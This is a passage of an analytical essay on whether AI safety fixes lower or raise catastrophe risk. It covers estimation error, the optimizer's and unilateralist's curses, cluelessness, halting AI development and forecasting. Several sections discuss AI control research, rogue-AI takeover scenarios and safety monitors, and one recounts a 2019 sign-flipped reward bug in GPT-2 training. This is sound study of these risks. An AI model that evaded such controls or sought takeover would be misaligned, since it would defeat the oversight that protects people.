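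Anonymous warnings address the fear of blame more directly. They also remove the chance of fame, so they could reduce exaggeration as well as silence. But readers can't check an anonymous warner's competence or interests. Caviola suggests publishing the reasons behind a warning along with the warner's expertise and type of employer. That might work for pandemics, but so few people understand some AI systems from the inside that such a description could easily identify the warner.

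Organisations could instead ask all their experts to list and estimate risks at regular intervals, as Caviola also suggests. An expert who raises an unlikely danger would then be answering a question, and would have less reason to fear looking alarmist. Participants in one of the *Crying wolf* studies were also much more willing to warn if they would not be the first. Hubinger and Marks spoke up soon after Coxon did, and Benton wrote that Coxon's resignation had made him want to say more. Nolan reports that in July, before Coxon spoke up, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

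Rewarding people for admitting possible harm would reverse the incentive that Dai describes, but he warns that it could produce "risk management theaters", in which organisations display concern without managing much risk. Outsiders can more easily check whether a company has published a list of dangers than whether it acts on the list. A commenter on his post described the opposite problem. Few people publicly invite others to find faults in their projects, so a project whose leaders do so looks unusually risky instead of well tested. The commenter thought this would change if the practice became common, but that making it common would be hard. Funders could start by asking every applicant how their project might do harm, so that no applicant looks worse for answering.

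Funders could also ask applicants for predictions that can be scored. A researcher might estimate the chance that a company will release its next model within three months of adopting a fix, and the chance that it would have done so without the fix. Only the first estimate can be scored, because nobody sees what the company would have done otherwise. Over several years, the scores would show whose forecasts of company behaviour deserve more trust, but not whether the fixes made a catastrophe more or less likely.

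## Why even unbiased estimates can get the direction wrong

An unbiased researcher can still be wrong about whether a safety fix helps. Unbiased estimates have errors that average zero over many cases, but any one estimate can be far from the truth. This is a particular problem for the net effect of a fix, because it is the difference between two uncertain numbers.

### Subtracting one uncertain number from another

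Suppose a researcher estimates that the direct effect of a fix lowers the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points and that the behavioural effect raises it by 4, for an estimated net benefit of 1 point. Each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points, so about two thirds of such estimates fall within 3 points of the truth. If the two errors are independent, the error in the net benefit has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. With no other evidence, there is a 41% chance that the fix raises the risk.

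To be 95% sure that the fix helps, the researcher would have to reduce each error from 3 points to about 0.4. If the error shrinks with the square root of the amount of evidence, that takes nearly fifty times as much evidence.

The errors may be correlated. Someone who overrates a fix may also overrate how strongly developers will respond to it, and the two mistakes then partly cancel. With a correlation of 0.5, the error in the net benefit falls to 3 points, but the chance of harm falls only slightly, to 37%.

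The fix lowers expected risk by 1 point despite its 41% chance of harm, so that chance is not in itself a reason to reject it. But someone who could learn the true effect beforehand, and drop the fix if it was harmful, would lower the risk by 2.2 points on average instead of 1.

### The best-looking fix of many

Unbiased estimates become misleading when someone compares several and picks the highest. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the option that looks best tends to disappoint, because it usually looks best partly because its estimate erred upward. In the paper's illustration, quoted in the forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With ten such options, the highest averages about 1.5.

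Suppose a funder compares ten safety fixes, each with the 4.2-point error from the first example. If none of them has any net effect, the best-looking one will appear to lower the risk by about 6.5 points. If all ten actually raise the risk by 2 points, the best-looking one will still appear to lower it by about 4.5.

If a funder has to pick one of the ten and the estimates are all equally reliable, they should still pick the one with the highest estimate. But it is a mistake to take that estimate at face value when deciding whether to fund anything. The problem is smaller if one fix is much better than the rest, because it doesn't need luck to come first. In a 2007 correction to some of their simulated figures, Smith and Winkler confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options differ more.

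The standard correction, which Smith and Winkler call "disciplined skepticism", moves each estimate towards the prior mean, the average effect one would expect of such a fix before studying it:

corrected estimate = prior mean + *w* × (estimate − prior mean).

The weight *w* is τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ is how widely the true effects of fixes vary and σ is the error in the estimate. If the effects vary little and the estimate is poor, *w* is small and the corrected value depends little on the estimate. The table shows the correction for the fix that appeared to lower the risk by 6.5 points.

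| Average benefit of such fixes (points) | True effects vary by 1 point | By 2 points | By 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| −1 (they usually do slight harm) | −0.6 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| −2 | −1.6 | −0.5 | 2.0 |

If the average fix has no net effect, the correction shrinks the estimated benefit but never turns it into a harm. If the average fix does harm, the correction can turn a benefit into a harm, and whether it does depends on numbers that nobody has. A drug company can look up how thousands of earlier drugs performed in trials, but there is no comparable record of how safety fixes changed the probability of catastrophe. Someone who accepts Dai's argument might assume an average effect of −2 for legible problems, while someone who thinks developers never wait would assume one well above zero, and both could apply the formula correctly.

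One way round this is to estimate the prior from the options themselves. If the estimates vary more than their errors can explain, the extra variation must come from real differences between the options. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used this kind of hierarchical analysis, as did a similar paper a year later. But with only ten fixes, the measured variance is uncertain by almost half. The method also can't detect an error that all the estimates share. For example, if they all relied on the same mistaken guess about how companies respond, all ten would be too high.

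The correction is still useful for comparing fixes. Suppose the prior mean is zero and true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points. A fix with an estimated benefit of 6 points and a standard error of 6 shrinks to 0.6, while one with an estimated benefit of 3 and a standard error of 1 shrinks only to 2.4. A modest fix whose consequences are well understood can therefore be a better choice than one with a larger estimated benefit but a very uncertain effect on developers.

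### When one person can publish alone

The highest estimate can also decide the outcome without anyone deliberately choosing it. Suppose several research groups independently discover a method that makes AI systems easier to control but would also speed up their deployment. Each group wants only to reduce risk, and each can publish on its own. If publication would do harm, most groups may realise this and stay silent, but the method will still become public if one group mistakenly decides to publish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse.

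In one model, an action has a true value of −1, and each group's estimate of that value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single group wrongly judges the action worthwhile 16% of the time. The chance that at least one group makes this mistake is about 50% with four groups and 82% with ten, even if none of them is biased or selfish.

Groups can compensate by demanding a larger apparent benefit before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the values of such actions vary around zero by about 1, each of two groups should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. With four groups, the higher threshold reduces the chance of a harmful publication in this example from 50% to 9%. If the method is actually worth +1, there is still a 94% chance that somebody will publish it.

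Voting works even better in the model. With five groups, the chance that at least one wrongly wants to publish is 58%, but the chance that a majority do is only 3%. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who can't hold a vote should imagine one and follow the likely result. They also give a real example of collective restraint from 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA. The microbiologists resumed it under guidelines agreed at a conference the following year.

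These remedies assume that the groups make independent mistakes. If they all misjudge, for the same reason, how companies will respond, voting will not correct the error. A group's mistake also matters less if someone else would soon publish the method anyway, because the mistake then changes only the publication date.

Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that mavericks have often been right. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. In AI safety, the objection is strongest for warnings, which one person can also publish alone. People already hold back unpopular warnings for fear of blame, and a rule of deferring to colleagues would make this worse.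 The case for conformity is stronger for methods that nobody can withdraw.

The curse also works in reverse when one party can block something that needs everyone's agreement. A joint halt to AI development could fail because a single developer wrongly thought the halt would do harm.

### Considerations nobody has thought of

So far, we have assumed that someone has thought of both effects of the fix. Bostrom uses the term "crucial consideration" for a fact or argument that would reverse a judgement about whether an action helps, and there may be several for a safety fix. A fix reduces danger, which is good, but it also brings deployment forward, which may be bad. If the developer would have deployed anyway, the fix is good again.

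Suppose each new consideration has a 30% chance of reversing the current verdict. If one is missing, the current verdict has a 70% chance of matching the final one. If three are missing, the chance is 53%, hardly better than a coin toss. If each has only a 5% chance of reversing the verdict, the current verdict has an 86% chance of matching the final one with three missing. The reliability of the current verdict therefore depends on how many considerations are missing and how likely each is to reverse it.

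Dai took the late appearance of his own argument as evidence that many others remain undiscovered. In the comments on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, he remarked that the argument was only a short step from familiar ideas, yet readers could not point to an earlier explicit statement of it in two or three decades of serious discussion of AI risk. He wondered what else everyone was missing. One reply suggested that simple ideas can be hard to find because there are far more possible lines of thought than people to explore them. Other readers said that safety researchers had long understood the point without writing it down, which would make its late appearance weaker evidence that people had overlooked it.

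*AMA*, a 2026 question-and-answer session with the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni, includes a similar disagreement. DiGiovanni suggested an example from animal welfare as a clear reversal. Persuading people to eat less beef seems good, but they may eat chicken instead, and it takes many more chickens than cows to produce the same amount of meat. The questioner replied that people had been discussing this problem since at least 2007 and that, in their experience, people concerned with doing the most good had once talked constantly about undiscovered considerations, but recent discussions were mostly more precise versions of those from 2016. DiGiovanni answered that people often know about a danger in outline but underrate it until they see exactly how it could happen.

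### Cluelessness and unawareness

The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two ways of being clueless about the consequences of an action. In simple cases, the unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad. Helping a stranger across the road might change who is born a century later, but there is no reason to expect those people to be better or worse, so it is reasonable to ignore the possibility. In complex cases, there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Safety fixes are a complex case because there are substantial reasons to expect both protection and faster deployment, and those reasons won't simply cancel.

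People have never conceived of some possible outcomes and know others only vaguely, such as "misaligned AI takes over". *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that any single probability or value for these outcomes would be arbitrary. DiGiovanni therefore uses a set of probability distributions, and accepts that one action is better than another only if it is better under every distribution in the set.

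His example is AI control, research on preventing harm from AI systems even if their goals are bad. He considers four kinds of future: rogue AI permanently takes control, benevolent people do, malevolent people do, or something else happens. He finds pairs of plausible assumptions under which the work changes from good to bad. The last two columns give the work's effect on the value of the future, in arbitrary units.

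| What changes between the two cases | Value in the first case | Value in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| A future under benevolent people is worth 2.0, or only 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| The work lowers the chance of rogue AI by 0.5 percentage points, or raises it by 0.5 | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| The work prevents some rogue AI futures, and benevolent people mostly benefit, or other futures mostly replace them | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

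Much of this uncertainty is about what makes a future good. The work lowers the chance of rogue AI by 2 percentage points in both cases in the first row, and by 0.2 points in both cases in the third. Someone who only wants to prevent an AI takeover would support the work in all four cases. The effect on the chance of a takeover reverses only in the second row, for reasons such as complacency at AI companies. The third row could also matter for expected risk if the "other futures" include a catastrophic war.

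DiGiovanni estimates that control work could change the chance of rogue AI by anything from a 2-point fall to a 1-point rise. He says he made up these numbers to make the point that nobody has good grounds for narrower ranges. Someone who treated every value in that range as equally likely would conclude that the work lowers the chance by half a point on average. DiGiovanni rejects this step because nothing in the evidence supports equal weights over many others. He and his critics disagree mainly about whether to take it.

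A common objection is that effects nobody has thought of should cancel out on average. DiGiovanni (2026) replies in *Cluelessness* that each newly discovered danger should change what we expect of the undiscovered ones, and there is no reason for the result to balance exactly. Another reply, *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, compares a missing consideration to an unfinished calculation. The thinker already had the relevant facts but had not yet combined them, so an estimate is an interim result to update as the calculation continues. This explains why it is sensible to have a provisional estimate, but it doesn't show that the current one has the right sign.

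In August 2026 a competition attracted 76 essays criticising DiGiovanni's argument. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that the winning essays did not significantly change the judges' minds. This is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges.

The argument is most convincing for the goal he has in mind, the welfare of everyone affected over the whole future of the universe. He accepts that people can trust their judgement when they understand how an action works and have succeeded repeatedly in similar situations. Judging whether a fix lowers the probability of catastrophe over the next twenty years falls between these two cases. Nobody has repeated experience of preventing AI catastrophes, but researchers can observe some of the steps by which a fix affects risk, such as whether companies release models sooner after it. Better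 evidence about those steps could narrow the range in the second row of the table without settling what a good future would be.

### Halting development as the predictable option

A commenter on Dai's original post argued that anyone who takes missing considerations seriously should feel clueless about how to reduce AI risk. Dai was unsure, but said he agreed "directionally but not fully". He thought stopping AI development suffers least from this problem because it changes the world least, which makes it the easiest option to predict and steer. People could then look patiently for the crucial considerations, and build advanced AI only once they seemed to have found the most important ones.

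Dai's reply is plausible for a short halt that everyone observes. Next year's world would be more like today's without more powerful AI than with it. People could also end the halt if it proved to be a mistake, but they might not be able to undo the deployment of a dangerous system.

The effects of a long halt would be harder to predict. Governments would have to monitor computing power around the world, perhaps for decades, and prevent anyone from developing AI in secret. That could give a few institutions enormous power, which is one of the dangers Dai lists. Existing models would remain dangerous, and computers would probably keep improving, so development might be very fast when it resumed. There is also no obvious way to tell when people have found the most important considerations, because nobody has noticed the missing ones.

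Most people can only campaign for a halt, and the effects of a campaign are harder to predict than those of a halt. Suppose a worldwide halt would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, while a partial halt, in which only the careful developers stop, would raise it by 5. A campaign with a 20% chance of producing each would lower expected risk by 1 point. If it instead had a 10% chance of producing a worldwide halt and a 30% chance of producing a partial one, it would raise expected risk by half a point. Someone who campaigns for a halt therefore has to predict how companies and governments will respond, as does someone who works on a safety fix.

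### Which outcome to count

People can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether a fix helps, because they want to prevent different outcomes. The clearest example is the claim that nearly aligned AI could cause more suffering than completely unaligned AI. An AI with an arbitrary goal, such as maximizing paperclips, might kill everyone but would have little reason to create minds that suffer. An AI with almost the right goals would care about conscious beings, and a small mistake in its goals could lead it to create huge numbers of them in terrible conditions.

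A small accident at OpenAI shows how an error can turn a nearly correct goal into its opposite. In 2019, a bug reversed the sign of the reward while researchers were training a version of GPT-2 on human ratings. The raters had given very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce it. If the original goal had been meaningless, reversing it would only have produced different nonsense.

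The following invented figures show how alignment research could prevent catastrophes and still make suffering more likely.

| Outcome | No further alignment research | Some research | Much more research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI, no lasting suffering | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Nearly aligned AI, enormous suffering | 5% | 8% | 4% |
| Aligned AI | 45% | 52% | 86% |

Suppose some research lowers the total chance of catastrophe, meaning extinction or enormous suffering, from 55% to 48%, but raises the chance of enormous suffering from 5% to 8%. People who consider the two equally bad would welcome this research, while those who consider enormous suffering far worse might oppose it. The second group would support it, though, if they could be sure that much more research would follow.

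This argument depends on how close AI systems' goals would be to human goals without the extra research. One participant in an online debate compared the problem to a game of darts in which the bullseye is a good future, other parts of the board are terrible, and missing the board scores zero. Better aim is risky for a player who usually misses the board. But the participant expected developers to try to give AI a human-like notion of suffering, and to succeed even without charitable funding. They would hit the board anyway, so better aim should move them towards the bullseye. Another participant was not convinced that better aim would reduce suffering overall, even if developers were certain to hit the board.

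Nobody has evidence about how much suffering nearly aligned superintelligence would cause, so the claim gives little reason to expect alignment research to do harm. It does give researchers a reason to prefer methods that fail safely. For example, they could avoid building a system whose goals become the worst possible ones if a single sign is wrong.

### Errors in forecasts of AI progress

Estimates of a fix's effect usually depend on a forecast of how fast AI will advance. Averaging many forecasts cancels out errors in different directions, but not an error most forecasters share.

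Forecasters who misjudge when an AI system will be ready can also misjudge whether solving a safety problem raises or lowers expected risk. In the two-problem model with a 50% chance that the developer waits, suppose forecasters expect the system to be ready in year 5. Solving problem A in year 4 instead of year 6 then seems to lower expected risk by about 9 percentage points. But if the system is actually ready in year 3, solving A earlier can only shorten a wait, so it raises expected risk by about 3 points.

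The same error can make another fix look useless when it would help. Solving A in year 2 instead of year 4 makes no difference if the system is ready in year 5, but it lowers expected risk by nearly 8 points if the system is ready in year 3. Faster progress than expected makes some fixes better and others worse, depending on whether they are finished before the system is ready.

Researchers can later check whether they correctly forecast AI's arrival. It is harder to check forecasts of how a company will respond to a safety fix and what it would have done without one. In *AMA*, DiGiovanni doubted that even a much better forecasting record over a few years would make people precise enough about the far future.

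### Acting without knowing the direction

Anyone who has to decide now needs a rule for acting under this uncertainty. The most familiar rule is to maximise expected value using one's best guesses, which always gives an answer and uses every piece of information, however weak. DiGiovanni objects that the answer may depend on an arbitrary number. His opponents point out that people have to choose something, and he replies that having to choose isn't a reason to prefer either option.

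*A case for ignoring unawareness* discusses a pragmatic defence of best guesses, on which we may as well assume that DiGiovanni is wrong, because if he is right, there is no good reason to choose one action over another. DiGiovanni answers that people have other reasons for acting, such as honesty and compassion, which can guide them even if they are clueless about the total consequences. A researcher who can't tell whether a fix will lower expected risk should still be honest about what it fails to do, which would also make developers less likely to overrate it.

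A more cautious rule is to choose an action only if it looks better under every plausible model. This guards against relying on one convenient assumption, but a single extreme model can prevent any verdict. If a fix looks better than doing nothing under 99 models and worse under one, the rule ranks neither option above the other. People who treat that result as a reason to do nothing are adding a preference of their own.

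In a prize-winning essay that Aldred and Tremlett describe, Magnus Vinding proposed a measure of degree instead. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. If the net benefit of a fix could be anywhere from −1 to +5 points, the midpoint is 2 and the half-width is 3, so the score against doing nothing is 2/3. A range from −5 to +1 would score −2/3. This gives an answer in more cases, but it depends on where the ranges end, and one of the judges thought those limits are hopelessly vague in practice.

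A combination of projects can be robust even if no single project is. Suppose a funder doesn't know whether developers would wait for a legible problem to be solved.

| How the funder spends the money | Change in risk if developers would wait | Change if they wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the legible problem | +5 points | −10 points |
| Explaining an illegible problem | −10 points | +2 points |
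| A minor project that helps slightly either way | −1 point | −1 point |
| Half on solving, half on explaining | −2.5 points | −4 points |

The first two projects each do harm in one case. Explanation does slight harm if developers won't wait, because it takes researchers away from other work. If half the money has half the effect and the projects don't interfere with each other, dividing the money between the two lowers the risk in both cases, and by more than the minor project does.

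The example resembles the argument that won the competition, in which Elliott Thornley showed that even someone who refuses to commit to one set of probabilities can rule some actions out. In the example, the minor project is never the best choice, whatever the chance that developers would wait. Someone who followed their best guess would put all the money into one of the first two projects, and would lower the risk by more if the guess was right. Thornley would allow either project, since each is best under some plausible belief. One judge objected that this is very thin support for a choice, because staying at a relatively responsible AI company could be best under one set of beliefs and terrible under another that favours leaving to push for a pause.

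A third approach is to take reversible steps first and learn from them. If the funder thinks there is a 50% chance that developers would wait, spending everything on explanation lowers expected risk by 4 points. A funder who could first find out whether developers would wait would lower it by 10 points whatever the answer. Finding out would therefore be worth it unless the delay added more than 6 points of risk.

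A trial will seldom reveal so much. A company can test a new monitor on one product and remove it if staff start giving the model too much freedom, but it may respond differently to a major fix than to a small one, and the full response may take years. Some steps are also less reversible than they look. A researcher can stop working on a method but can't withdraw it once others have copied it, and a company that removes a faulty safeguard can't get back the months it would have waited without it.
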